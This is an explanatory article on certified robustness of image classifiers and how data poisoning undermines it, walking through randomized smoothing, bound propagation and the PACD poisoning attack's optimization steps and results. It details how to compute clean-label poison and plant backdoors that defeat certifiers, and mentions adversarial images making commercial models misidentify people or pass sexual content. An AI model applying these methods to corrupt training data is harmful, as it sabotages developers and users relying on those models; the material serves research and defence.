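# How poisoned training data undermines certified robustness

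## What a robustness certificate promises and what it takes for granted

A robustness certificate is a proof that a trained machine-learning model's prediction on a particular input, such as a photograph of a ship, will stay the same under any alteration smaller than a stated size. Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a model misclassify them. The proofs deal with changes made after training. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, changing or adding training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can leave a model with certificates that cover only very small alterations, or with no certificates on inputs the attacker chooses, but every remaining certificate will still be valid.

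### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which searched for the tiny change to a test image that would most increase a network's error. Changes too small for a person to see could alter the prediction arbitrarily, and the altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", which is still a fair working definition.

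A change of this sort, made to an input after training, is called a test-time perturbation. Researchers usually measure its size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to shift a thousand pixel values by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels each.

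Current systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a standard attack against publicly available image encoders, then showed the resulting pictures to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get six models to misidentify people or let sexual content through, and between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the model and the task.

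If we measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails, the result depends on the attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A strong attack with 200 search steps and ten random restarts found no perturbation within the permitted size that changed the network's answer, but exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that the network classified as a two.

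Whole defences can also look more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a method that had kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) under a standard suite of attacks. Under an attack adapted to the defence, with the same perturbation limit, accuracy fell to 11% and 14%. Measurements can also understate robustness, as an earlier version of this evaluation did because a bug let perturbations reach ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues exempt only adversarial training from the general record of failure among empirical defences. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, which improves measured robustness but does not prove that the model is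 robust.

A certificate covers every perturbation below the stated size, including those nobody yet knows how to find, whereas a defender who sees an attack fail learns only about that attack.

### Randomized smoothing

The certificates that matter most for the poisoning literature come from randomized smoothing. Most later work uses the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often.

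Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Cohen and his co-authors proved that g returns the same class at every input within an ℓ2 distance r of x, where

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes about 0.52, and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The distance r is the certified radius.

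With σ = 0.25, if f returns "ship" on 99% of the noisy copies and the runner-up on 1%, then r = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. If f returns "ship" on 70% and the runner-up on 30%, r is about 0.13. In both cases g answers "ship" and may be correct. An accuracy score would not distinguish the two cases, although the first certified radius is more than four times as large.

The reasoning behind the formula is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose we know only that f returns "ship" on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy copies move with it. Among all functions that fit the known share, the one that loses the most "ship" votes splits the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its "ship" share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the move. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a move of 0.25 leaves at least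 91% of the votes, while a move of 0.58 can leave only half, which is no longer a majority. A real network may lose fewer votes, but the radius holds for every f because it is calculated from this worst case. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier (the procedure that tries to prove robustness at an input) estimates it by sampling. In the 2019 experiments, it drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to get a lower confidence bound on p_A. It took p_B to be at most 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound on p_A was not above one half, the certifier abstained, meaning it gave no prediction. The confidence level limited the chance of a wrong certificate to at most one in a thousand. The guarantee is therefore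 probabilistic, but the small failure rate comes from the random sampling and does not depend on f.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the confidence bound on p_A is just below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplification of p_B can also reduce the certified radius when there are many classes. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.09 at σ = 0.25, while the simplified one cannot certify any radius.

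A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a σ of 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, and 49% of test images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. Certifying 12% of the images to a radius of 3.0 required a σ of 1.00, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

The theorem in the 2019 paper "holds regardless of how the base classifier f is trained", which is why the method scales to networks of any design. The size of the certified radius, however, depends on training. A network that has seen only clean images will often fail on noisy ones, so developers train f on images with Gaussian noise added. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect for the "ship" class of CIFAR-10 at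 σ = 0.25. The mean certified radius was close to zero with ordinary training and about 0.5 when the same architecture was trained with noise. The theorem applied equally to both models, so the difference came entirely from training.

### Bounds pushed through the network

The other large family of certifiers analyzes the network directly, without noise or voting. In principle, such a certifier could check every possible perturbation exactly, but this problem is NP-complete for the common kind of network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero). Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that an exact solver could need several hours for a single example on a network with 300 neurons. Practical certifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. Any certificate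 they issue is correct, but a prediction they fail to certify may still be robust, because their bounds may be too loose to show it.

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and his co-authors study, is the simplest of these. It replaces each pixel value with an interval of plus or minus ε around it, then computes the lowest and highest values each neuron in the next layer could take. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The certifier repeats this layer by layer up to the final class scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation of size up to ε can change the prediction.

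Computing intervals takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, but it loses information. Two neurons that always rise and fall together get separate intervals, so the next layer's bounds must allow for one being at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and their co-authors, keeps more of this information. It encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines, then works backwards through the layers to bound each final score between two linear functions of the original input. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a small ball have a simple closed form, which CROWN uses to compute a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that could change the prediction. For a network of more than 10,000 neurons, the 2018 implementation computed this bound in about a minute on one processor core.

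These methods give deterministic guarantees, mostly for small ℓ∞ perturbations and for smaller networks than smoothing can handle. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train a CIFAR-10 network, and an exact solver could verify about 32% of the test images at ε = 8/255. On a downscaled version of ImageNet at ε = 1/255, they verified about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Verification tools have advanced since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest among eight teams on sixteen regular and nine extended benchmarks.

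How much a certifier can prove depends on how the network was trained. Interval bounds on an arbitrary network are often too loose to be useful. They become tight when the developer includes them in the training loss, because the network then adapts to them. The certifier's success therefore depends on a property the network learned from its training data, and a network trained on different data may lack that property.

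### Certified accuracy, average radius and the two times to certify

Each certificate covers one input, so researchers mostly use two summary figures to describe a whole model. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test points, with misclassified points and abstentions counted as zero.

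ACR is convenient but can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noise samples. In their example, with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 samples per input, such a classifier scores 0.913, while one that classifies every input correctly with 90% of the votes scores 0.909. This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

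For poisoning, the choice of test points therefore matters at least as much as the average. If a data set has ten equal classes, each with an ACR of 0.5, and an attacker wipes out every certificate in one class, the overall ACR falls only to 0.45. A developer could easily attribute that drop to an unlucky training run. The damage is obvious if the developer computes the ACR for the affected class alone, which falls from 0.5 to 0.

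Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish between running a certifier offline, before release, and online, while the system is in use. Offline, a developer runs the certifier on a held-out test set and reports, for instance, that 60% of the images have a certificate. That figure is a statistical estimate, and it applies to the model in use only if the inputs resemble the test set. Online, the system runs the certifier on each input as it arrives and returns the prediction if the certifier finds a proof. Otherwise, it abstains and hands the input to a fallback, perhaps a slower method or a human operator. An attacker can exploit the delay or extra work this causes.

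An online certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant within a certified radius of the input the model received. If the original input lies within that radius, the model would have given the same prediction for it. Lorenz and colleagues write that the certificate can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, but this is too strong, because someone may well have made a change too small to affect the prediction.

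Online certification is also slow under randomized smoothing. In 2019, a full certificate took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, whereas a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. These delays give a developer good reason to certify the test set once and then trust the result.

### Data poisoning

Everything so far concerns a trained model. Data poisoning attacks the training process, and a poisoning budget limits how many training examples the attacker may change and how much they may change each one.

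In the crudest poisoning attacks, an attacker tries to lower a model's accuracy, either overall or on chosen inputs, for example by mislabeling training images. Anyone who contributes to a crowdsourced data set can try this. Developers routinely test accuracy, so a broad drop is the effect they are most likely to notice.

In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example has a label that looks correct to a person. The attacker imperceptibly alters a picture of a ship, for example, and leaves the label "ship" alone, so someone who looks through the data will find nothing wrong. This suits an attacker outside the victim's organisation, who can, as Mehra and colleagues suggest, put the images online and wait for someone to scrape them. The hard part is working out which imperceptible alterations will have the intended effect on a model that does not exist yet.

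A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that stays dormant until the model receives an input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch of pixels, a sticker on a traffic sign or a pair of unusual glasses. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a few training images that carry the trigger and a false label, though clean-label versions work with correctly labelled images. The attacker needs access to both the training and the inputs the model sees in use. Access to training can be indirect, through a few injected examples, or direct, if the attacker is the supplier who trains and sells the model. A supplier is a much stronger opponent because it controls the training objective as well as the data, but it is a realistic one, since companies routinely buy trained models.

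### What poison can do to a certified model

Write the smoothed classifier as g_D, to mark that it came from training on a data set D. A certificate at an input x is then the statement that g_D(x + δ) = g_D(x) for every δ smaller than r. The statement ranges over all small perturbations δ. It does not range over data sets. If an attacker replaces D with a poisoned D′, the developer ends up with a different classifier, and the certifier issues statements about that one. They are all true, because the theorem holds for any classifier whatever. As Lorenz and his co-authors observe, breaking the guarantees of a sound certifier is mathematically impossible, and poisoning does not break them. It changes which model the developer is certifying. (Proofs that range over data sets do exist. They are poisoning certificates, and a different technique produces them.)

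This leaves an attacker with three targets, which require different kinds of access and leave different traces.

Poisoning may shrink a model's certified radii while leaving its predictions correct. In the example above, poison that cut the vote share for "ship" from 99% to 70% would reduce the certified radius from 0.58 to 0.13 without changing a single prediction. The clean-label attack by Mehra and his co-authors, first released in 2020 and published in 2021, aims to shrink radii in this way. Certification before release does reveal the small radii, because they occur on ordinary test images, but the developer has nothing to compare them with. A class with poor certificates may be poisoned or may just be hard, and the developer would need a model trained on clean data to tell which.

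A backdoor can target the certifier instead of the label, so that certification fails on inputs containing the trigger. Certified accuracy still looks good on the held-out test set because that set contains no triggers. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to inputs and the certifier can no longer find a proof. The developer will see a run of abstentions if they certify each input, but will not see these failures if they certified only before release.

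Randomized smoothing limits how small such a trigger can be. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so adding a trigger reduces the simplified radius by at most the trigger's ℓ2 size. A trigger must therefore have a size of about 0.58 or more to reduce a radius of 0.58 to zero. Certifiers that check one fixed perturbation size offer less protection, because even a slight shift of the input brings in perturbations that the earlier proof did not cover.

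A certificate proves that a prediction is constant, but the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "ship" is perfectly robust in this sense. If a backdoored model returns "truck" on 99% of the noisy copies of a ship image containing the trigger, the certifier will issue a radius of 0.58 for "truck", the same as it would for a correct prediction. Certified accuracy would count this as a failure on a labelled test set, but the developer's test set has no triggered images, and inputs in deployment have no labels. The system therefore returns the wrong answer with a valid certificate instead of abstaining and running the fallback.

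## How the 2021 attack on randomized smoothing computes its poison

Mehra and colleagues presented the Poisoning Against Certified Defenses (PACD) attack at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2021. The attack targets the certified radii of one chosen class. They needed a new method because existing poisoning attacks failed when the victim trained for robustness.

They showed this with a conventional clean-label poison. They altered every ship picture in the CIFAR-10 training set so that a network trained in the ordinary way would misclassify ships, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels). With ordinary training, the poison lowered accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the victim added Gaussian noise to the training images, as developers do for randomized smoothing, the same poison lowered accuracy only from 88.8%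 to 88.4%.

The poison more likely failed because the attacker had tuned it to a training procedure the victim did not use than because the noise masked it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 0.03 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves an image much further than that in total, but typically by only 0.25 along any one fixed direction, so a pattern repeated across a whole class could still stand out. Mehra and colleagues call the apparent protection a false sense of security, and they designed PACD to attack robust training directly.

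### One optimization inside another

An attacker can judge a set of poisoned images only by the model that results from training on them. PACD therefore solves two nested problems, which Mehra and colleagues write roughly as follows:

minimize R(D_val; θ*) over u, where θ* is the θ that minimizes L_robust(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ).

Here u is the set of poisoned images, D_poison is those images with their original, correct labels, D_clean is the rest of the training data, and θ is the network's weights. In the inner problem, the victim trains the network to find the weights with the lowest robust training loss, L_robust. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses u to minimize R, the ACR of the target class on D_val, a set of clean images that the attacker keeps aside. No pixel value in u may differ from the original by more than ε.

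Conventional poisoning also has two levels, but its inner level is ordinary training and its outer objective targets accuracy. PACD replaces both. Its outer objective does not require wrong predictions, but they still help the attack because a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero.

The poisoning budget in the main experiments was generous. The attacker could alter every training image of the target class, with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, that was about 4,500 of 45,000 training images, or about 14 million pixel values. The attacker also had a copy of the clean training data and about 500 clean validation images from the target class. The attacker had to assume a network design and a training method, but did not need access to the victim's training run.

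### A radius with a usable slope

To choose 14 million numbers, the attacker needs a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel would affect the outer objective. A certifier estimates the certified radius by counting how the network classifies noisy copies of an image, for instance 17 out of 20 as "ship". A very slight change in the network's weights changes its class scores slightly, but almost never changes how it classifies any of the copies. The count stays at 17, so the estimated radius doesn't change, and differentiating it directly gives a gradient of zero.

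Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, met the same obstacle when they wanted to train networks to have large radii. The true probability of a "ship" vote does vary smoothly with the weights, they note, and the trouble comes from estimating it with a finite number of whole votes. Their solution, which PACD also uses, is to let each noisy copy split its vote. If the network gives class c the score s_c, that class receives the share

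e^(βs_c) / (the sum of e^(βs) over all classes),

where the number β, the inverse temperature, controls how nearly the winner takes everything. Suppose there are two classes and "ship" leads by 0.1. In a normal count, "ship" gets the whole vote. With β = 1 it gets 52% of the vote, and with β = 16 it gets 83%. If it leads by 0.5, β = 16 gives it 99.97%.

The averages of these shares over the noisy copies replace p_A and p_B in the smoothing formula, which gives a "soft" radius that changes smoothly with the weights. As β grows, the soft radius approaches the real one, but a very large β brings the original problem back because only nearly tied copies still contribute any slope. Zhai and colleagues used β = 16 in their experiments, as did Mehra and colleagues.

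Zhai and colleagues also proved that the soft radius is a valid certified radius for a classifier that decides by the averaged shares. PACD does not rely on this proof, because the attacker uses the soft radius only to search for poison. The victim's certifier later counts whole votes on 100,000 noisy copies as usual. If the soft radius approximated the usual certified radius poorly, the attacker would find weaker poison, but the damage measured afterwards would still be valid.

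### Three ways of training for certified robustness

The inner problem depends on how the victim trains, and Mehra and colleagues built versions of PACD against three methods.

Gaussian augmentation, the simplest training method, trains the classifier on noisy images, and smoothing normally relies on it. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy and clean images hardly overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. In PACD's inner problem, the simulated victim minimizes the usual classification loss on one noisy copy of each image.

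*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which combines noise with adversarial training. SmoothAdv searches a small ℓ2 ball around each training image for the point where the smoothed classifier does worst, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of that point. Salman, Yang and colleagues found that the search has to target the smoothed classifier's own loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, which corresponds to a loss of 0.8. Averaging the two copies' separate losses instead gives 3.5, nearly all of it from the second copy. A search that raises this average can end up mainly lowering the second copy's probability further, which hardly changes the smoothed prediction. Cohen and colleagues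 had tried an attack of this kind with little success.

SmoothAdv adds a third level of nesting to PACD's optimization, because each simulated training step includes a search for adversarial examples. Mehra and colleagues limited the computation by using two search steps and one noisy copy per image.

MACER, the method that Zhai and colleagues proposed, needs no search. It trains on the soft radius directly. For a correctly classified image, let ξ be the bracket in the radius formula, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), computed with soft shares. MACER adds to the classification loss a penalty of

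(λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and γ is a cap. Without the cap, a few easy images would dominate the gradient and make training unstable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 2.5 at a share of 0.5 but 300 at 0.999. With γ = 8 and σ = 0.25, the penalty disappears once the soft radius reaches 1.0. When PACD attacks MACER, the soft radius therefore appears at both levels. The simulated victim increases it on the training images, while the attacker decreases it on clean validation images.

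Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using a network of 110 layers at σ = 0.25:

| Training method | What it adds to ordinary training | ACR | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | Noise on the images | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | Noise on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier | 0.538 | 82.9 |
| MACER | Noise and a penalty on small soft radii | 0.556 | 61.6 |

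SmoothAdv still certified more images at a radius of 0.75 (47%, against 43% for MACER), so the ACR column does not show which model is better. The training times matter more to the attacker, who has to simulate training while searching for poison. Mehra and colleagues simulated versions that took less computation than the victim's training would. For example, against MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they used two noisy copies per image and λ = 1 to generate the poison, but 16 copies and λ = 12 to train the victim's model. The poison therefore had to work on a training run noticeably different from the simulated one.

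### From the certified radius back to the pixels

The poisoned pixels affect the outer objective only through the weights that training produces. An attacker could calculate this effect by differentiating through the whole training run, but that would take a lot of computation. PACD instead uses the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus that lets it calculate the effect from the final weights alone.

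Consider a case with a single poison value u and a single model parameter v. Let ζ(u, v) be the training loss and ξ(u, v) the attacker's objective (a different ξ from the bracket in MACER). When training has finished, v is at a minimum of ζ, so the slope of ζ with respect to v is zero. If the attacker changes u slightly, v has to move by just enough to make the slope zero again. This gives

dv/du = −ζ_uv / ζ_vv,

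where the subscripts mark second derivatives. The numerator measures how strongly u tilts the training loss at the current v, and the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves there, which limits how far v moves. The full effect of u on the attacker's objective is then

dξ/du = ξ_u − ξ_v · ζ_uv / ζ_vv.

For example, suppose the training loss is ζ = ½(v − u)² + ½(v − 0.8)². Its minimum over v lies halfway between u and 0.8, so with u = 0.2 the trained parameter is v = 0.5. The second derivatives are ζ_vv = 2 and ζ_uv = −1, so dv/du = ½. If the attacker's objective is v − 0.2, reducing u by 0.1 reduces the objective by 0.05.

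For a neural network, ζ_vv is a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. A network with 100,000 weights would have a matrix of ten billion entries, and the formula requires its inverse. Mehra and colleagues use an algorithm called ApproxGrad, which approximates the vector q that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the weights. This avoids computing the inverse. ApproxGrad improves q step by step with an ordinary optimizer, and each step needs only the product of the matrix and a vector, which software can compute without storing the matrix.

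For Gaussian augmentation and MACER on CIFAR-10, one round of the attack runs as follows:

1. Train the simulated network for ten steps on batches of 200 images, of which 20 are poisoned.
2. Compute the soft radii of 20 clean validation images from the target class, and take ten steps towards the vector q.
3. Use q to compute the gradient for the poisoned pixels, and move them in the direction that reduces the soft radii.
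4. Bring any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit.

Against SmoothAdv, the attack takes only one training step per round instead of ten.

The gradient is approximate for several reasons. Ten training steps do not bring the network to a minimum, and ten solver steps do not find q exactly. The formula also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many local minima. No theorem guarantees that PACD finds the best poison for a network, or even a good one, so its effectiveness has to be tested experimentally.

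Because there are many local minima, a poison computed against one continuous simulated training run could adapt to the minimum that run reached. The victim will start from different random weights and probably reach a different one. PACD therefore restarts the simulated network from new random weights after every few updates to the poison. Mehra and colleagues found that these restarts helped the poison remain effective when the victim trained from scratch.

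### What the poison does to a linear classifier

Mehra and colleagues could work out the best poison exactly for a very simple model. Each input is a single number, and the classifier assigns inputs left of a boundary t to one class and inputs right of it to the other. Both classes have the same number of training points, and training places t halfway between the class means. The attacker targets the class on the left.

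Certified radii are easy to calculate here. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that the certified radius equals the distance from the input to the boundary. The ACR of the target class is therefore the average distance from its points to t, counting any point on the wrong side as zero.

The attacker may move each training point of the target class by at most ε. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if ε is smaller than the gap between the class means, the only best poison is to move every target point by the full ε away from the other class. Moving the points by up to ε shifts their mean by up to ε, which shifts the boundary t by up to ε/2 in either direction. As t moves, the target class's ACR changes at a rate equal to the share of target points that the model classifies correctly. This share cannot be negative, so moving the boundary left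 never raises the ACR, and the attacker should move it as far left as ε allows.

Suppose the target class has mean 0.2, the other class has mean 0.8, ε = 0.1, and all points lie close enough to their class means that none cross the boundary. Training on clean data puts the boundary at 0.50, an average of 0.30 from the target points. The attacker subtracts 0.1 from every target point in the training set, which lowers their mean to 0.1 and moves the boundary to 0.45. Clean target points still have mean 0.2, so their average distance from the boundary falls to 0.25. This is the same calculation as in the example with u and v above, where a shift of 0.1 in the poison reduced the attacker's objective by 0.05.

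The attacker makes the target class look more distinct than it is, so the trained model draws the boundary too close to the real examples. This may seem surprising, because anyone trying to blur the distinction between two classes would probably push them together.

When ε is at least as large as the gap between the means, the theorem gives a second locally optimal poison, which pushes the target class past the other one. The trained classifier then swaps the sides it assigns to the two classes. In the example, this would take a shift of at least 0.6, which would be obvious in an image.

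A corollary covers attackers who can poison only part of the target class. Shifting a fraction α of its points by ε̃ does the same damage as shifting all of them by αε̃. The paper states this for large perturbations, but the reasoning also holds for small ones because the boundary depends only on the class mean. In the example, an attacker who controls half of the target class needs shifts of 0.2 to move the boundary to 0.45, and one who controls a tenth needs shifts of 1.0, the entire range of a pixel value. By the same rule, altering a tenth of a class by 0.03 would do no more damage than altering the whole class by 0.003, less than one brightness level. Unlike a linear model, a neural network need not follow this rule, since it can respond to much more than the mean of a class.

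Mehra and colleagues tested PACD's numerical solution against the theory on two clouds of points in a plane. The clouds had centres at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, and ε was again 0.1. Before poisoning, the distance from the target centre, (0.2, 0.2), to the boundary is 0.4243. The best poison subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates of each target point, which moves the boundary to pass through (0.45, 0.45). The distance is then 0.25 × √2, or 0.3536. The paper gives 0.3546, apparently a misprint, because its formula for the reduction, ε/√2, also leads to 0.3536.

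The measured ACR fell from 0.405–0.414 to 0.354–0.359, depending on σ. The paper points out that the poisoned figures are close to the predicted distance, but the drop was 0.046 to 0.058, less than the predicted 0.071. Part of the mismatch arises because the prediction is the distance from the centre of the cloud, while the ACR counts misclassified points as zero. Applying the ACR's rule to clouds this wide gives expected values of about 0.435 before poisoning and 0.371 after, a drop of 0.064. The measured radii are a little lower than these values throughout, but the attack reduced the ACR by roughly the predicted amount.

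### Certifying on clean and on poisoned images

Mehra and colleagues used clean test images to measure PACD's damage to neural networks, which included cuts of more than 30% in the target class's ACR. A developer may not have clean images, and would naturally hold out part of the collected data for testing. If the attacker altered the whole target class before the developer collected it, the held-out images of that class carry the same poison as the training images.

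We can infer from Theorem 1 what such a developer would see, at least for the linear classifier, though this is not a result in the paper. A random split leaves the training part as poisoned as before, so the boundary still moves to 0.45. The held-out target points come from the poisoned source and average 0.10, which puts them 0.35 from the boundary. The other class is clean and averages 0.80, so it is also 0.35 away.

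| Training data | Held-out data | ACR, target class | ACR, other class | ACR, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Poisoned | Clean | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With clean held-out data, the overall ACR is the same as it would have been without the attack, because the other class gains as much as the target class loses. The problem shows only in the ACR of each class. With poisoned held-out data, both classes have the same ACR, and it is higher than it would have been without the attack. The developer would see an improvement, although the average radius for real target-class inputs has fallen by a sixth.

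How far this applies to neural networks is uncertain. PACD computes a separate perturbation for each image, and these perturbations need not act as a simple shift away from the other classes when a network has curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions. Certified radii on held-out poisoned images might rise, stay the same or fall. A developer with even a modest set of images from a trusted source could find out by computing the target class's ACR on both sets. In the linear example, the same model would have an ACR of 0.35 on the collected images and 0.25 on the trusted ones.

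## What the 2021 attack did to certified radii

Mehra and colleagues tested PACD mainly on the digit 8 in MNIST and the "ship" class in CIFAR-10. They altered every training image of the target class, then trained five models on the poisoned data as a victim would, starting each from different random weights. They certified these models on 500 clean test images of the target class and compared the results with those of models trained on clean data.

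Both networks were small. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 500 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was ResNet-20, a standard image classifier with 20 layers. With ordinary training on clean data, they reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

As a baseline, Mehra and colleagues made a cruder poison by watermarking. They laid a random image from another class over each target image at 10% opacity, then applied PACD's pixel limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. This helps to separate the effect of PACD's optimization from the effect of contaminating a class at all. It is a weak baseline, though, because blending in other classes moves the target class towards them, which in the linear example from the previous section would enlarge the target's certified radii. The conventional clean-label poison, which failed against noise training, is a more demanding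 comparison because the attacker had optimized it.

### The fall in average certified radius

The table gives the target class's ACR for all three training methods on CIFAR-10 and for Gaussian augmentation on MNIST. The MNIST figures are averages over three models.

| Data and target class | Training method | σ | ACR, clean training data | ACR, poisoned training data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
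| CIFAR-10, ship | Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, ship | MACER | 0.25 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, ship | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.73 | 51% |

Mehra and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack can reduce the target class's ACR by more than 30%. Every row here shows a drop of more than 30%, and the drop in the first row is far larger. However, on MNIST, the ACR of models trained with SmoothAdv fell by only about 25% to 27%.

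The differences between training methods are hard to interpret. MACER lost the smallest share of its ACR on CIFAR-10, but the attacker's simulation also differed most from the victim's training in that case. Training directly on the radius might give some protection, though an attacker with more computing power could have simulated MACER more accurately and perhaps done more damage.

The SmoothAdv result has a different problem. Mehra and colleagues trained the victim's model with the same reduced version of SmoothAdv as in the simulation, without the random flips and crops they used with the other two methods. The resulting clean model had a slightly lower ACR on ships than the one trained with plain Gaussian augmentation, whereas SmoothAdv was well ahead of Gaussian augmentation in the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, which covered all ten classes and used a deeper network. The 46% fall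 therefore describes a reduced version of SmoothAdv, and the full version might do better or worse.

### Lost predictions and smaller radii

The attack targets the certified radius, but much of the damage under Gaussian augmentation came from wrong predictions and abstentions, which count as zero in the average certified radius (ACR). Certified accuracy on ships, the share of ship images classified correctly with a radius above zero, fell from 85.76% to 26.84%.

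Dividing the ACR by this share gives the mean radius of the correctly certified ships, which was about 0.61 with clean training data and 0.22 with poisoned data. The number of correctly certified ships and their mean radius each fell by roughly two thirds, which together accounts for the 89% drop in ACR.

In the previous section's example with two clouds of points, poisoning cut the linear classifier's ACR by 11% to 14% but lowered its accuracy on the target class only from 90% to about 88%. That is close to ideal for a stealthy attacker, since the radii shrink while most predictions stay the same. By contrast, the ResNet-20 trained with Gaussian augmentation lost both accuracy and certified radius.

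A developer who looked separately at clean, correctly labelled ship images would almost certainly notice this drop. With 500 test images, a figure near 86% would vary by chance by only one or two percentage points, so 27% would stand out. The drop would be harder to notice in certified accuracy over the whole test set, which would fall by only about six percentage points if the other nine classes stayed the same. If the developer had held out test images from the poisoned collection, even the figures for ships might look normal.

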